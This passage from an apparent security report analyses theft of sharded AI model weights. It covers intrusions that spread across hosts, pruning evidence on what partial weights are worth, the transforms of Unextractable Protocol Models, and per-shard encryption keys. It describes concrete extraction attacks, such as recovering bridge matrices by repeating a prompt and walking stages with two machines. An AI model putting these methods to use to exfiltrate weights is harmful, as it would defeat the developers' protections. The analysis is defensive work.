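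Early detection helps most against slow ways of collecting shards. An intruder who waits for the cluster to assign new shards to one host may need weeks, which gives the operator many chances to notice. But one who can use the scheduler can start a program on every host almost at once, so discovering the break-in the next day may be too late to keep it on one host. The attacker would still have to move the stolen weights out of the data center.

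### From cases to probabilities

None of this evidence shows how often a break-in spreads beyond one host. An advisory describes a flaw that attackers could use, and its severity score measures how bad the result would be, not how often it has happened. Estimating a probability from advisories would require knowing how many clusters run the affected configuration and how many of those clusters attackers have entered. The count of 230,000 exposed Ray servers doesn't help, because nobody knows how many belong to clusters that hold parts of a valuable model.

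Published incident reports probably make break-ins look more likely to spread than they are. An attack that shuts down a dozen supercomputers makes the news, while a company that evicts an intruder from one server has little reason to announce it. Published reports can also understate the spread, since a careful thief would try to copy the weights without disturbing the service. The technical press reported that the supercomputer attackers wanted to mine cryptocurrency, but Davenport thought the mining might be camouflage.

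None of these reports describes an attacker who assembled a leading developer's model from shards on several hosts. Perhaps nobody has done it, or perhaps a victim didn't notice or kept quiet.

An operator can get better evidence by giving a test team control of one randomly chosen host and seeing whether it can reach all the others. In the 18-host example, splitting the only replica backfires if the chance of spreading exceeds about 12%. The team would have to fail all of 24 independent tests before the operator could be 95% confident that the chance is lower than that. After ten failures, the operator could only be 95% confident that it is below 26%. Tests on identical hosts are also not fully independent, because a team that misses a flaw on one host will probably miss it on the next, and a better attacker may know about it.

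## What part of a model is worth without the rest

An intruder who compromises only one host still gets that host's share of the weights. Splitting protects the model only if that share is worth less than the same fraction of the whole model's value. The best evidence comes from pruning, in which researchers delete parts of a trained model to make it cheaper to run, then measure what it can still do.

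Pruning results make a thief's prospects look better than they are. Researchers who prune a model have all of it, so they can run it on sample problems and delete the parts that contribute least. A thief gets whichever parts were on the compromised host. Most pruning experiments also remove half of the model or less, while a thief who compromises one host may be missing anywhere from about half to 95% of it.

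### Missing layers

With pipeline parallelism, a host holds a block of consecutive layers. In *When Fewer Layers Break More Chains*, Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2025) removed a few layers at a time from two small reasoning models, one of them Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, which has eight billion parameters. Qwen3-8B's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell only gradually. Its score on AIME24, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems that can take thousands of tokens of reasoning, dropped sharply after the loss of a single layer and was close to zero once 10% of the layers were gone.

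Letting the models reason for longer didn't make up for missing layers. With two or three layers missing, Qwen3-8B barely improved when Wang and colleagues raised its reasoning limit from 512 to 8,192 tokens. The other model, s1.1-7B, tended to get stuck in loops after losing one layer. On one AIME problem, it correctly found the prime number 17 and then kept repeating the same statement about it.

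In *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) removed 25% of the layers from several models with two to eight billion parameters, then retrained them on a single GPU. One pruned version of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B recovered about 90% of its original score on multiple-choice tests, but only 63% on tests where it had to write out a solution, a program or a summary.

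In some of these experiments, Shrestha and colleagues removed the last quarter of the layers. This resembles a theft of the first three of four pipeline stages, because the missing layers were not chosen for being unimportant. Even after retraining, most of the pruned models stayed below 65% of their original scores on the writing tests, regardless of which layers they had lost.

Shrestha and colleagues also removed single layers to see what each contributes. They gave the models 200 sums such as (7 + 5) − 6 and checked only the first token of the answer. Removing some layers near the middle of Llama made it fail many of these sums, so the model had lost some of its arithmetic and not just its ability to write a long solution. Removing layer 23 from a Qwen model sharply increased the number of unbalanced parentheses in the programs it wrote. Removing other layers made little difference, and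 summaries of news articles mostly stayed good. The positions of the critical layers varied between models, so a thief can't assume that a particular stage is the valuable one.

One stolen stage out of four is much less usable than any of these models, because it is missing 75% of the layers instead of 25%. A middle stage can't even produce text on its own, because it lacks both the table that turns tokens into numbers at the start of the model and the final layer that turns numbers back into tokens.

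### Missing slices

Under tensor parallelism, each GPU in the four-GPU example computes one of four terms that add up to the layer's result. A thief with one GPU's slice lacks the other three terms, but the slice contains matching pieces of both matrices, so it still works as a complete, narrower layer. Stealing one slice is therefore equivalent to width pruning, which keeps all the layers but removes some of the internal units (neurons) from each.

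The narrower layer would give very different results from the original. If the four terms are equally large and unrelated to one another, one slice lacks 75% of the layer's output, measured by squared length. The same loss occurs in every layer, and each layer passes its errors to the next.

Experiments on width pruning also show that the same number of weights can be worth very different amounts. *TENP* (2026) presents a method that keeps some experts of a mixture-of-experts model whole and removes neurons from the others, leaving about 60% of the weights in the routed experts by the paper's arithmetic. When 30% of the experts in DeepSeek-V2-Lite stayed whole, the model scored 38.7% on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics problems. When half stayed whole and the others lost more neurons to compensate, it scored 25.3%. The score on an easy multiple-choice science test fell less, from 78.5%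 to 70.9%.

These researchers also chose which neurons to keep, while a tensor-parallel slice contains whatever neurons the software assigned to it. A thief would probably have to retrain the slice heavily before it was useful. Shrestha and colleagues note that methods for partly restoring a pruned model's ability to write out solutions typically need billions of tokens of training data.

If an operator doesn't run tensor parallelism across hosts, one host has all the slices of a layer, so slices matter less than layers or experts.

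### Missing experts

A model can still work after losing a large share of its experts if someone chooses carefully which ones to remove. *REAP the Experts* (Lasby, Lazarevich and colleagues, 2025) describes a method developed at the AI chip company Cerebras. The method runs the model on sample tasks, measures how strongly each expert affects the result when the router uses it, and deletes those with the least effect in each layer, without retraining.

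Lasby and colleagues used this method to remove half the experts from Kimi K2 and from Qwen3-Coder, a 480-billion-parameter programming model. The table shows the models' scores before and after the removal, in percent.

| Test | Kimi K2, complete | Kimi K2, half the experts | Qwen3-Coder, complete | Qwen3-Coder, half the experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short programming tasks | 63.1 | 62.4 | 63.6 | 61.9 |
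| Fixing real software (SWE-bench Verified) | 55.4 | 57.6 | 54.0 | 52.2 |
| Multiple-choice questions | 78.0 | 64.3 | 75.0 | 69.2 |
| Using tools over several turns | 35.5 | 16.4 | 38.0 | 37.1 |

Both models could still program almost as well without the removed experts. Kimi K2's score on multi-turn tool use fell by more than half, and both models lost some general knowledge. This is probably because Lasby and colleagues used programming examples to help choose which experts to remove, so experts for other subjects were more likely to be removed. Layer pruning, by contrast, damaged programming but had little effect on most multiple-choice answers.

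The results depended heavily on how they chose the experts. When they instead kept the half that the router used most often, Kimi K2's score on short programming tasks fell to 5.6% and Qwen3-Coder's to 1.0%. Neither model fixed any of the software in SWE-bench. In another experiment, Lasby and colleagues chose experts using general web text instead of programming examples, and several models could no longer write a coherent program. The choice matters even in Mixtral, which has only eight experts per layer. *Mosaic Pruning* (2025) compares two careful ways of keeping six of the eight, which scored 29% and 51% on GSM8K.

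A thief usually can't choose which part of the model to steal, so the closest comparison is random pruning. *Reconstruction-Optimized Expert Pruning for Mixture-of-Experts Language Models* (Markovic-Voronov, Prastakos and colleagues, 2026) includes it as a baseline. The paper's own method, OptEP, looks for the set of experts that together best reproduce each layer's original output. The table gives some of the paper's results, in percent, before any retraining.

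| Model | Experts kept per layer | Subject | Random | Most used | OptEP | Complete model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 32 of 128 | Mathematics | 0.0 | 1.4 | 83.5 | 96.4 |
| Qwen3-235B | 32 of 128 | Mathematics | 0.7 | 0.1 | 91.9 | 97.6 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 32 of 128 | Mathematics | 1.4 | 26.5 | 80.5 | 97.9 |
| Qwen3-235B | 64 of 128 | Mathematics | 0.6 | 93.2 | 96.1 | 97.6 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 64 of 128 | Mathematics | 27.1 | 74.9 | 96.2 | 97.9 |
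| Qwen3-235B | 96 of 128 | Programming | 0.0 | 64.4 | 64.2 | 66.7 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 96 of 128 | Programming | 22.4 | 32.2 | 64.3 | 65.3 |
| Mixtral | 6 of 8 | Programming | 40.3 | 37.5 | 47.6 | 59.3 |

Qwen3-235B solved 92% of the mathematics problems with a well-chosen quarter of its experts, but none of the programming problems with a random three-quarters. The fraction of experts stolen is therefore, by itself, a poor guide to what the stolen set can do.

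The number of experts each token uses helps to explain why random losses are so damaging. Qwen3 sends each token to eight of the 128 experts in a layer. If the router uses all experts equally often and a random quarter are missing, a token loses two of its eight on average. It has only a 9% chance of finding all eight, and this repeats in every layer. Mixtral sends each token to two of eight experts. With two experts missing, a token still has a 54% chance of finding both of the experts it needs, which fits Mixtral's milder damage.

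GLM-4.5-Air did better than the Qwen models after random pruning, perhaps because it has a shared expert, which Markovic-Voronov and colleagues did not prune. DeepSeek-V3 has one too. A thief who takes the common part of such a model and some of its routed experts may therefore get somewhat more use out of them than from the same parts of a model without a shared expert. Even so, GLM-4.5-Air lost about two-thirds of its programming score when a quarter of its experts were missing.

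A random score of zero may also exaggerate the damage for simpler tasks. When Markovic-Voronov and colleagues kept the most-used half of Qwen3-30B's experts, the model solved 66% of a set of mathematics problems. Lasby and colleagues got 86% on the same problems with the same rule for choosing experts, but they turned off the model's long reasoning. The two teams also used different sample data, so reasoning may not explain the whole difference. An effect of reasoning would fit the results for models with missing layers, which failed first on long chains of reasoning.

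The experts on one host are probably closer to a random set than to one an intruder would choose. Operators try to spread busy experts evenly across hosts, so the experts that matter most for mathematics, for example, are likely to be scattered. An intruder could record where the router sends programming requests and then look for the hosts with the most useful experts. But each host holds a fixed set of experts, so collecting even a well-chosen half might require breaking into most of the hosts.

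### Models partly hidden in secure hardware

Studies of models on phones and other devices consider a real attacker rather than a researcher who has the whole model. A company that puts its model on a customer's device can hide part of it in a trusted execution environment, an isolated area of the hardware that the device's owner can't read. Running an entire model there can be up to 50 times slower, so designers hide some of the weights and leave the rest exposed. *TransLinkGuard* (2024) describes the usual goal as making theft as hard as it would be for someone who can only query the model and see its answers.

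Zhang, Gong and colleagues (2023), in *No Privacy Left Outside*, showed that five designs of this kind missed that goal by a wide margin. They attacked models that classify images. Their attack has three steps:

1. Find a public model with the same architecture as the target, or an equivalent one.
2. Replace its weights with the target's exposed weights wherever those are available.
3. Send the target some images and train the combined model on its answers. The number of images was less than 1% of the number in the target's training data.

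One target was ResNet18, trained to sort pictures into 100 categories. With all its weights exposed, a thief's copy was right 82% of the time. If the attackers had to rely on the public model and queries alone, their copy was right only 15% of the time. The partial defences left them much closer to the first figure than the second:

| What the defence hid | Accuracy of the stolen copy (ResNet18, 100 categories) |
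|---|---|
| Nothing | 82% |
| The last layer | 70% |
| The first four layers | 78% |
| The largest 1% of the weights | 75% |
| A random 20% of the layers | 79% |
| Non-linear layers, with the other weights disguised | 79% |
| Everything | 15% |

Averaged over three models and four sets of images, copies stolen from the partly hidden models were 3.8 to 4.3 times as accurate as copies made from queries alone. Zhang and colleagues then looked for how much of a model a designer has to hide. In AlexNet, they hid layers starting from the output end. For two sets of images, this gave full protection against theft once the hidden layers did 39% of the computation, but for the other two it took 100%. They found no rule for predicting how much a designer would need to hide.

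The exposed weights also revealed information about the training data. With the last layer of ResNet18 hidden, Zhang and colleagues could tell in 81% of cases whether a particular picture had been in the training set, compared with 50% for guessing. Hiding the last layers had seemed reasonable because Mo, Shamsabadi and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Characterizing and Limiting Information Exposure in DNN Layers*, had retrained a small image model one layer at a time and found that the later layers stored the most information about individual training pictures. But a layer that reveals little about the training data can still be very useful to someone who wants a working copy of the model.

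These attackers were in a much stronger position than someone who has broken into one host. They lacked only a small part of the weights, as if they had broken into all but one or two of the hosts, and they could fill the gap from a public model. The owners of the target models had started from the same kind of public model and trained it further, so the public version of a missing layer was already close to the right one. A thief who steals half the weights of a model adapted from an openly released one can take the other half from the original, but a large language model trained from scratch has no such public replacement.

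Language models seem to have no small group of layers that a designer could hide to protect the rest. *SecureInfer* (2025) argues that image models process information in a fairly orderly sequence, while language models spread meaning across many layers and the attention units within them. Choosing what to hide by depth therefore works poorly. The single-layer experiments by Shrestha and colleagues support this view, since the critical layers varied by model and task.

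Later designs mostly stopped trying to choose which layers to protect. According to *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (2026), early systems put the most sensitive layers in the secure area, while newer ones send disguised calculations to an ordinary GPU and remove the disguise afterwards. But Zhang and colleagues used the public model to recover 95% of the disguised weights when they attacked the fifth design. *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* (2026) reports an attack on similar methods for language models. The attack works because the directions of a weight matrix's columns remain recognisable however a designer combines the usual disguises.

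### Rebuilding the missing part

A thief with part of a model could keep the stolen weights fixed and train new ones to fill the gaps. This saves less computing than one might expect. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six operations per parameter for each token: two to compute the output, two to carry the error back through the model, and two to work out the changes to the weights. Fixing the stolen weights avoids the last two for those weights, but the thief still has to run every layer and carry the error back as far as the lowest new layer.

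| Stolen part of a model with four equal stages | Computing per token, compared with training all four |
|---|---|
| First stage only | 83% |
| Last stage only | 92% |
| First three stages | 50% |
| Last three stages | 75% |

A thief with one stage would therefore save 8 to 17% of the computing per token. Any bigger saving has to come from needing fewer tokens than the original developer did.

The answers of the complete model can serve as training data. Shrestha and colleagues had unpruned models solve the practice problems from GSM8K and then retrained all the weights of the pruned models on the solutions. They tested the results on new problems of the same kind:

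| Model | Pruned | Pruned and retrained | Complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.9% | 51.5% | 79.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 2.1% | 65.2% | 89.4% |
| Mistral 7B | Not given | 11.3% | 46.1% |

Two of the three models regained about two-thirds or more of their original scores, at very little cost compared with training a model. Mistral regained only a quarter. All three had been trained specifically for this test, so the table probably overstates how much general ability they recovered. Wang and colleagues retrained their pruned models on up to 10,000 examples of mathematical reasoning. The models that had lost two or three layers improved substantially but fell well short of the originals, and the gap widened as the models reasoned for longer.

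Much more training doesn't necessarily close the gap either. Shrestha and colleagues tested a version of Llama 3.1 8B from which NVIDIA had removed half the layers. NVIDIA had then trained it on about 94 billion tokens to imitate a complete model. After some further retraining, it still scored only 49% as high as the complete model on GSM8K and 34% as high on a programming test. But 94 billion tokens is only about 0.6% of the 15 trillion used to train the original model, so a thief with a larger budget might get much further. Shrestha and colleagues treat this result as only suggestive because NVIDIA's methods and data differed from theirs.

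A thief can also collect answers from the complete model if it is available as a public service. At half a cent per thousand tokens, 94 billion tokens would cost about $470,000, far less than training a leading model. But the operator might well notice a customer buying that much text. A service also usually returns only text, while NVIDIA could use any of the complete model's internal results.

Anyone with access to the service can collect its answers and use them to train an open model. Stolen weights are worth only what they add to what this method already provides. Zhang and colleagues measured this for image models by comparing the results of their attacks with copies made from queries alone. None of the pruning studies on language models includes a similar comparison. A thief whose fragment scores close to zero would probably do better to start from a good open model, unless the fragment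 greatly shortens training.

An intruder who stays on the host has better training data than a customer does. Under pipeline parallelism, an intruder who also sends prompts to the service can see the activations that the earlier stages produce for each prompt. Under expert parallelism, the intruder could record the outputs that experts on other hosts return.

Recordings like these could make rebuilding much easier, because the thief could train each missing piece separately. One DeepSeek-V3 expert has about 44 million parameters, and each of its outputs is 7,168 numbers, so about 6,100 recorded outputs contain as many numbers as the expert has parameters. A thief would need more than that, since the expert is non-linear and ordinary traffic may not exercise all of it. The software may also add several experts' outputs together before returning them, which would make the individual outputs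 harder to separate.

Markovic-Voronov and colleagues tested something similar, though not as an attack. After pruning a model, they adjusted the remaining experts to match each layer's original output as closely as possible. This raised the GSM8K score of Mixtral with four of its eight experts from 13% to 28%, compared with 48% for the complete model. Qwen3-235B with 32 of its 128 experts improved from 92% to 95% on harder problems. These experiments started with a well-chosen set of experts, so it isn't clear how much the method would help with a random set.

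### Useless, a head start or nearly the whole

Long and colleagues propose a ratio for valuing a stolen part of a model. It is the computing an attacker needs to produce an equally good model from that part, divided by the computing used to train the original. The part is nearly worthless if the ratio is close to one and nearly as good as the whole model if it is close to zero. In their tests on mismatched shards, retraining took at least 60% of the tokens needed to train from scratch. The pruning studies don't measure this ratio, because none of them continued training until the model was as good as before.

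One host in DeepSeek's 18-host decode group holds at most 6% of the routed experts, so the weights stolen from it would almost certainly not work as a model. Markovic-Voronov and colleagues didn't go below 25% of the experts for any model because performance dropped too far, even with carefully chosen experts. The host also holds nearly all the attention weights, which a thief could reuse in a new model of the same design. It is unknown whether that would shorten the training enough to matter.

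A host from a four-host prefill group has just over a quarter of the experts. Random sets containing that share of experts scored between 0 and 1.4% on mathematics, so stealing them gives an intruder a head start at best. They are more valuable if the intruder can stay and record traffic, or if the model is adapted from an open one.

A thief who stole from 16 of the 18 decode hosts, however, would lack at most 32 experts per layer, an eighth of the total. If the router uses experts equally often, a token would be missing one of its eight experts per layer on average, and would have all eight in about a third of layers. None of these studies tested random losses that small. The stolen model might be unreliable at first, especially in long reasoning, but the thief would need to rebuild only an eighth of the experts and could use the rest of the model to train them. An operator should therefore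 treat such a theft as the loss of the whole model.

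## Designs that use splitting as a defence

The weights of a finished model normally stay the same, so shards stolen months apart still fit together. Long and colleagues at Pluralis Research designed Unextractable Protocol Models (UPM) so that old shards stop fitting with newer ones. Secret sharing would protect the weights more strongly, but it is far too slow for a large language model. UPM runs at nearly normal speed because every host still computes with ordinary matrices.

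Pluralis wants the volunteers who train a model together to share the income from it. That income would disappear if a participant could copy the weights and sell access more cheaply. In *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem*, Long (2024) therefore set the goal that extracting a usable model should take more computing power than training one from scratch.

### Making old shards stop fitting

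UPM applies to pipeline parallelism. At regular intervals, a stage generates a random invertible matrix T and sends it to the next stage. The sending stage multiplies its last weight matrix by T, and the receiving stage multiplies its first weight matrix by T⁻¹. The two changes cancel out, so the model gives the same answers. Both stages are then supposed to delete T.

Suppose the first stage ends with a matrix V and the second begins with a matrix U, written here with a semicolon between rows:

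V = [1 2; 3 4] and U = [1 0; 1 1]

An input of (1, 1) becomes (4, 6) after V and (10, 6) after U. The first stage now picks a transform:

T = [2 1; 1 1], with the inverse T⁻¹ = [1 −1; −1 2]

The two hosts replace their matrices with:

VT = [4 3; 10 7] and T⁻¹U = [0 −1; 1 2]

The same input becomes (14, 10) after the first matrix and (10, 6) after the second, so the final result hasn't changed. But an intruder who copied the first stage before the transform and the second stage after it has V and T⁻¹U, which give (6, 8) instead of (10, 6). In a real model, every later layer would then receive wrong inputs.

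After a single transform, the intruder could repair the mismatch by multiplying the old V by T, because the second host received T. After several transforms, the intruder needs the product of all of them, which Long and colleagues call the bridge matrix, but a newcomer to the second stage knows only the latest one. New machines must wait for two transforms before joining, so that an attacker can't move from one stage to the next in consecutive steps.

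The real transforms are mostly orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect a list of numbers without changing its length. This keeps rounding errors small.

Most language models also have skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output. UPM has to put an extra matrix on that path, and the matrix depends on the transforms at both ends of the stage. An attacker therefore can't combine the first half of a stage from one day with the second half from another. Without skip connections, an attacker could do this and would only need to match neighbouring stages pair by pair.

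### The chance of collecting a matching set

For a model with skip connections, Long and colleagues estimate the attacker's chance of success as:

(T − 2)(3pR)^S

Here T is the number of time steps, with one transform per step. As before, p is the share of all machines that the attacker owns, R is the number of replicas and S is the number of stages. The attacker's chance of holding a given stage at some point within three consecutive steps is about 3pR. The attacker must hold each of the S stages at some point within the same three steps, and there are T − 2 such windows.

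The estimate keeps the assumptions of the earlier formula for volunteers' machines and adds that attackers know only the transforms of neighbouring steps. The approximation fails if 3pR is close to one, so the table uses the exact form:

1 − (1 − [1 − (1 − p)^(3R)]^S)^(T−2)

The table shows an 18-stage model over a million steps, which would take nearly a year at one transform every 30 seconds. Without transforms, the attacker would almost certainly succeed in every row.

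| Attacker's share of machines | Replicas | Chance of a matching set within a million steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10 | 3 × 10^-22 |
| 1% | 10 | 0.003% |
| 1% | 30 | Almost certain (50% within three days) |
| 1% | 100 | Almost certain (40% in any three steps) |

All four rows are within the ranges that Long and colleagues consider realistic. They say the chance stays small even over very long periods if 3pR is below about 0.2. That holds for 18 stages, but with ten, the lowest number they expect, the exact formula gives about a 4% chance over a million steps. As with plain shards, replicas make the attack much easier.

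In a company's own cluster, transforms would help most against an intruder who keeps returning. In the earlier example with 18 shards and ten replicas, an attacker had a 91% chance of collecting all the shards over five periods. If shards from different periods didn't fit together, that chance would fall to about 0.2%. This depends on the operator removing the intruder completely between periods, which is hard to confirm.

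### What the experiments measured

Long and colleagues applied 10,000 transforms to two small models, Qwen 2.5 with 0.5 billion parameters and Llama 3.2 with one billion. At 32-bit precision, the models' perplexity changed by less than 0.01. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of 20 is about as uncertain as if it were choosing between 20 equally likely tokens.

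At 16-bit precision, rounding errors built up until the models became unusable. Long and colleagues solved this by keeping a high-precision copy of each shard on disk, applying the transforms to that copy and reloading a 16-bit version into the GPU. They didn't test the 8-bit and 4-bit formats that large services use to save memory. At one transform every 30 seconds, 10,000 transforms cover only three and a half days, although their error analysis suggests the high-precision copy would stay accurate for much longer.

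For Llama 3.2 1B on an A100 GPU, this schedule added about 3% to response time, 0.1% to network traffic and 10% to GPU memory use. One transform takes about 0.05 seconds, or about 0.2% of 30 seconds, so the 3% figure makes sense if the 0.05 seconds applies to each of the model's 16 layers.

UPM also worked during training, with some restrictions. Three sizes of GPT-2 trained just as well with orthogonal transforms as without any, and training took 1.6% longer. With transforms that stretched the numbers more strongly, the smallest model's final loss (its prediction error) rose from 3.28 to 3.66. The method doesn't work with Adam, a widely used optimizer, because Adam stores squared gradients, and squaring removes the plus and minus signs needed to transform them. Long and colleagues used the Muon optimizer instead.

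One experiment tested whether a thief could repair mismatched shards by treating every layer of Llama 3.2 1B as a separate stage and combining layers from different time steps. The combined model had a perplexity above 60,000, about as bad as a model with random weights. When it was retrained on ordinary text, reaching a perplexity of 20 took at least 60% of the computing needed to reach it from scratch, and reaching 17 took about 80%.

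Long and colleagues express this result with the ratio introduced earlier, which they call the excludability ratio. It is the computing a thief needs to produce an equally good model, including any used to participate in the network, divided by the computing used to train the original. "Equally good" means within a chosen tolerance, such as 0.5 points of perplexity.

By this measure, the mismatched shards score 0.6 to 0.8, short of the goal Long set in 2024. Long and colleagues now argue that even a ratio just above 0.1 would make the attack too expensive for most attackers, but this depends on the attacker and the model. RAND puts the cost of training GPT-4 at $78 million. An attack on it would therefore cost about $8 million at a ratio of 0.1 and about $47 million at 0.6, either of which a government or a rival company could afford.

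A single experiment also can't show that the ratio is at least 0.6, because the ratio should describe the best possible attack. There are probably ways to use mismatched shards that take less compute than retraining the whole model.

### Cheaper ways to match the shards

A thief could train only the connections between stages. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) joined layers of different language models by learning a matrix and a constant that translate between them. The joined models didn't perform quite as well as the originals, because the two models used their activations differently. Shards from a UPM network have an exact translation, the bridge matrix. For Llama 3.2 1B, each bridge matrix has about 4.2 million numbers. A thief with four stages could leave the stolen weights unchanged and train only the three missing matrices, which come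 to about 1% of the model. Long and colleagues didn't test this attack. They also broke the connection between every pair of layers, whereas a host with several layers would give the thief a working block.

A thief may be able to calculate the bridge matrix without any training. If the same input passes through the network at two times, the activations between two stages differ only by the bridge matrix, so the thief can recover it with linear algebra. Long and colleagues acknowledge that this would bring the excludability ratio close to zero. They consider the attack impractical because the network sends random pieces of data to random replicas, so an attacker is very unlikely to see the same input twice. They also expect the network to detect an attacker who sends made-up activations.

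But a thief who is also a customer can send the same prompt twice. Llama 3.2 1B represents each token as 2,048 numbers, so the thief needs at least 2,048 tokens, or about 1,500 words. For DeepSeek-V3, the thief would need about 5,400 words. Some activations may be too similar to add much information, so the thief might need more text. Checks for made-up activations wouldn't catch the thief, because these activations are genuine.

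The thief would also have to find that prompt among other customers' requests, and orthogonal transforms make this easier. *Good-Enough LLM Obfuscation (GELO)* (2026), which presents a method for hiding activations from a GPU, explains that an orthogonal transform leaves certain patterns of similarity visible. UPM preserves the lengths of the activations and the angles between them, so a thief can compare these to recognise the prompt. One remedy in *GELO* is to use matrices that aren't orthogonal, but this increases rounding errors. UPM's training experiments suggest that its matrices can't be far from orthogonal.

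The formula assumes that attackers know only the transforms of neighbouring steps, but a dishonest host can keep every transform instead of deleting it. Even a host that deletes them can compare two copies of its own stage and calculate what changed. Another attack exploits this with two machines. One stays on stage 1 while the other leaves and rejoins until the network assigns it to stage 2. The second machine then stays there, recording transforms, while the first tries to get assigned to stage 3, and so on.

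In an 18-stage network with random assignments, this attack would take about 324 assignments on average, compared with 63 for a model without transforms. At the minimum wait of one minute per assignment, it would take five and a half hours, but a long queue of volunteers could stretch it to months. Long and colleagues suggest giving places to the machines that have waited longest, which would slow the attack. They also suggest letting machines keep their stage, which makes it easy for an attacker to stay and record transforms.

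### Attacks on similar disguises

UPM resembles the disguises that researchers have broken on phones and other devices. *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* shows why those disguises are weak. The device's secure area (enclave) has to undo them with little computation, so designers choose simple operations such as reordering or rescaling columns. Undoing a full random matrix would take the enclave as long as doing the GPU's work.

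Full random matrices are practical in UPM because the next stage's weights already contain the inverse. The attack in that paper therefore doesn't directly apply to UPM. In this respect, splitting a model makes a stronger disguise practical.

These methods still have a discouraging history. In August and September 2026, two different attacks broke ArrowCloak, which appeared in 2025. The first, in *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* (2026), needs only the disguised weights, the architecture and the public model that the owner started from, without any answers from the stolen model. *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* describes a system that saved time by reusing a fixed set of noise vectors. An attacker could learn the set and then recover the weights layer by layer. UPM avoids that mistake by generating new transforms every time.

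The evidence on orthogonal transforms is conflicting. *Privacy from Symmetry* (Yukhimchuk, Shulga and colleagues, 2026) used them to hide a customer's text from the company running the model. The customer uploads disguised weights to a server that also has the public version of the model. An attacker's ten best guesses for a token included the right one more than 35% of the time without the disguise and at most 1.3% of the time with it, even when the attacker tried to align the disguised weights with the public ones.

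But *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology* (2025), which looks for evidence that one model derives from another, includes a method for recovering orthogonal transforms. The method starts by comparing the two models' token tables, which the customers in Yukhimchuk and colleagues' study kept private, and this may explain the difference. That study also disguised most matrices on both sides, while UPM transforms many of them on only one side. A thief who knew a similar public model might therefore find UPM's transforms easier to recover. If the owner had started from an open model, the thief could try to align each stolen stage with that model separately and wouldn't need stages from the same time.

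A thief can use disguised weights without reversing the disguise if the model still works. *On the (In-)Security of the Shuffling Defense in the Transformer Secure Inference* (2026) describes an attack on a method that shuffles activations before showing them to one of the parties running a model. The attack recovers weights that work the same as the originals, though their rows and columns are in a different order. Similarly, UPM doesn't hide anything useful from a thief who copies all the stages between two transforms.

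### UPM in an ordinary cluster

An attacker who compromises one host by chance gets little from its single stage, with or without transforms. UPM helps if this attacker waits for the cluster to assign other stages to the host, or leaves and breaks in again later. It helps much less against an attacker who chooses hosts and keeps control of them. If a replica occupies 18 hosts, an attacker who breaks into all 18 can still copy every stage into the hosts' ordinary memory between two transforms, then move the stolen weights out slowly.

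Someone who controls the whole cluster can do the same at once, or turn off the transforms. Long and colleagues assume that most participants are honest and that no attacker can control every stage at the same time, but a malicious administrator controls every stage from the start.

UPM also doesn't suit the way most published deployments divide models between hosts. Each of DeepSeek's prefill hosts holds the attention weights of every layer and a share of the experts. To keep those weights consistent with the experts, every host would have to apply the transforms for every layer. An intruder on one host could record all the transforms and use them to match experts stolen at any time.

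No commercial service is known to use UPM. Long and colleagues simulated the network on single machines and didn't test UPM over real connections or against attacks that use timing or other side effects of computation. A developer with secret weights would need much stronger evidence before relying on it.

### A separate key for each shard

UPM leaves a host's own shard readable to whoever controls the host. Confidential computing tries to hide that shard from the host's operating system. The weights stay encrypted in storage, and a key service releases the key only to an enclave that can prove what software it is running, which is called attestation. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by the AI security company Pattern Labs and Claude's developer, Anthropic, explains how to do this for a whole model.

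Giving every shard its own key would extend that design, although the paper doesn't discuss it. Loading a shard would then work as follows:

1. The operator cuts the checkpoint in advance and encrypts each shard with a different key.
2. A host starts its enclave. The hardware measures the enclave's software and signs a document with the result and a temporary public key.
3. The key service checks the signature, the software and whether this host should have the shard.
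4. The service encrypts the shard's key with the temporary public key, so that only that enclave can read it.
5. The enclave decrypts the shard and loads it.

The check on the shard in step 3 is the new part, and attestation alone can't provide it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend a general-purpose loader that contains no secrets and can run different models. Every host would run the same loader, so their software measurements would match. The key service would also need each host's hardware identity and a trustworthy list of which host should have which shard. If hosts could write that list, an intruder could request every shard.

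When the enclaves work, an intruder with administrator rights on a host can't read any of the weights, and splitting the model adds little. Separate keys matter when an enclave fails. Someone who physically attacks one server, such as by reading its memory chips, might get that server's shard but not the keys to the others. An attacker who can choose which hosts to target would have to repeat the physical attack on each one. Separate keys protect much less against a software flaw in the loader, because the same exploit would probably work on all the hosts.

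The hardware also affects how much one failure exposes. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe two ways to load weights into a GPU or other processor with its own secure environment. In one, an enclave on the host's main processor decrypts the weights and encrypts them again for the GPU, so breaking that enclave can expose everything the host loads. In the other, the GPU gets the key, and the host only passes on data it can't read. An operator could then give each GPU its own key. In DeepSeek's 18-host decode group, one GPU holds about 3.3% of the model, while a host holds up to 8.6%.

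### Protection between hosts

Protecting each machine's memory doesn't necessarily protect the connections between machines. *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* mentions that NVIDIA's Hopper and Blackwell GPUs support confidential computing. A model split across hosts constantly needs links between processors, such as NVLink and InfiniBand, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic leave the security of those links outside their paper and treat the processor as a single device attached to a host.

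| Where the weights are | Protection with one key for the model | What separate shard keys add |
|---|---|---|
| In storage | Encryption | A stolen key opens only one shard |
| On the way from storage to a host | Encryption | The host can't decrypt other hosts' shards |
| In the memory of the enclave or GPU | Isolation from the host's operating system | A broken enclave has only its own shard |
| On links between GPUs or hosts | Not covered by the paper | Nothing |

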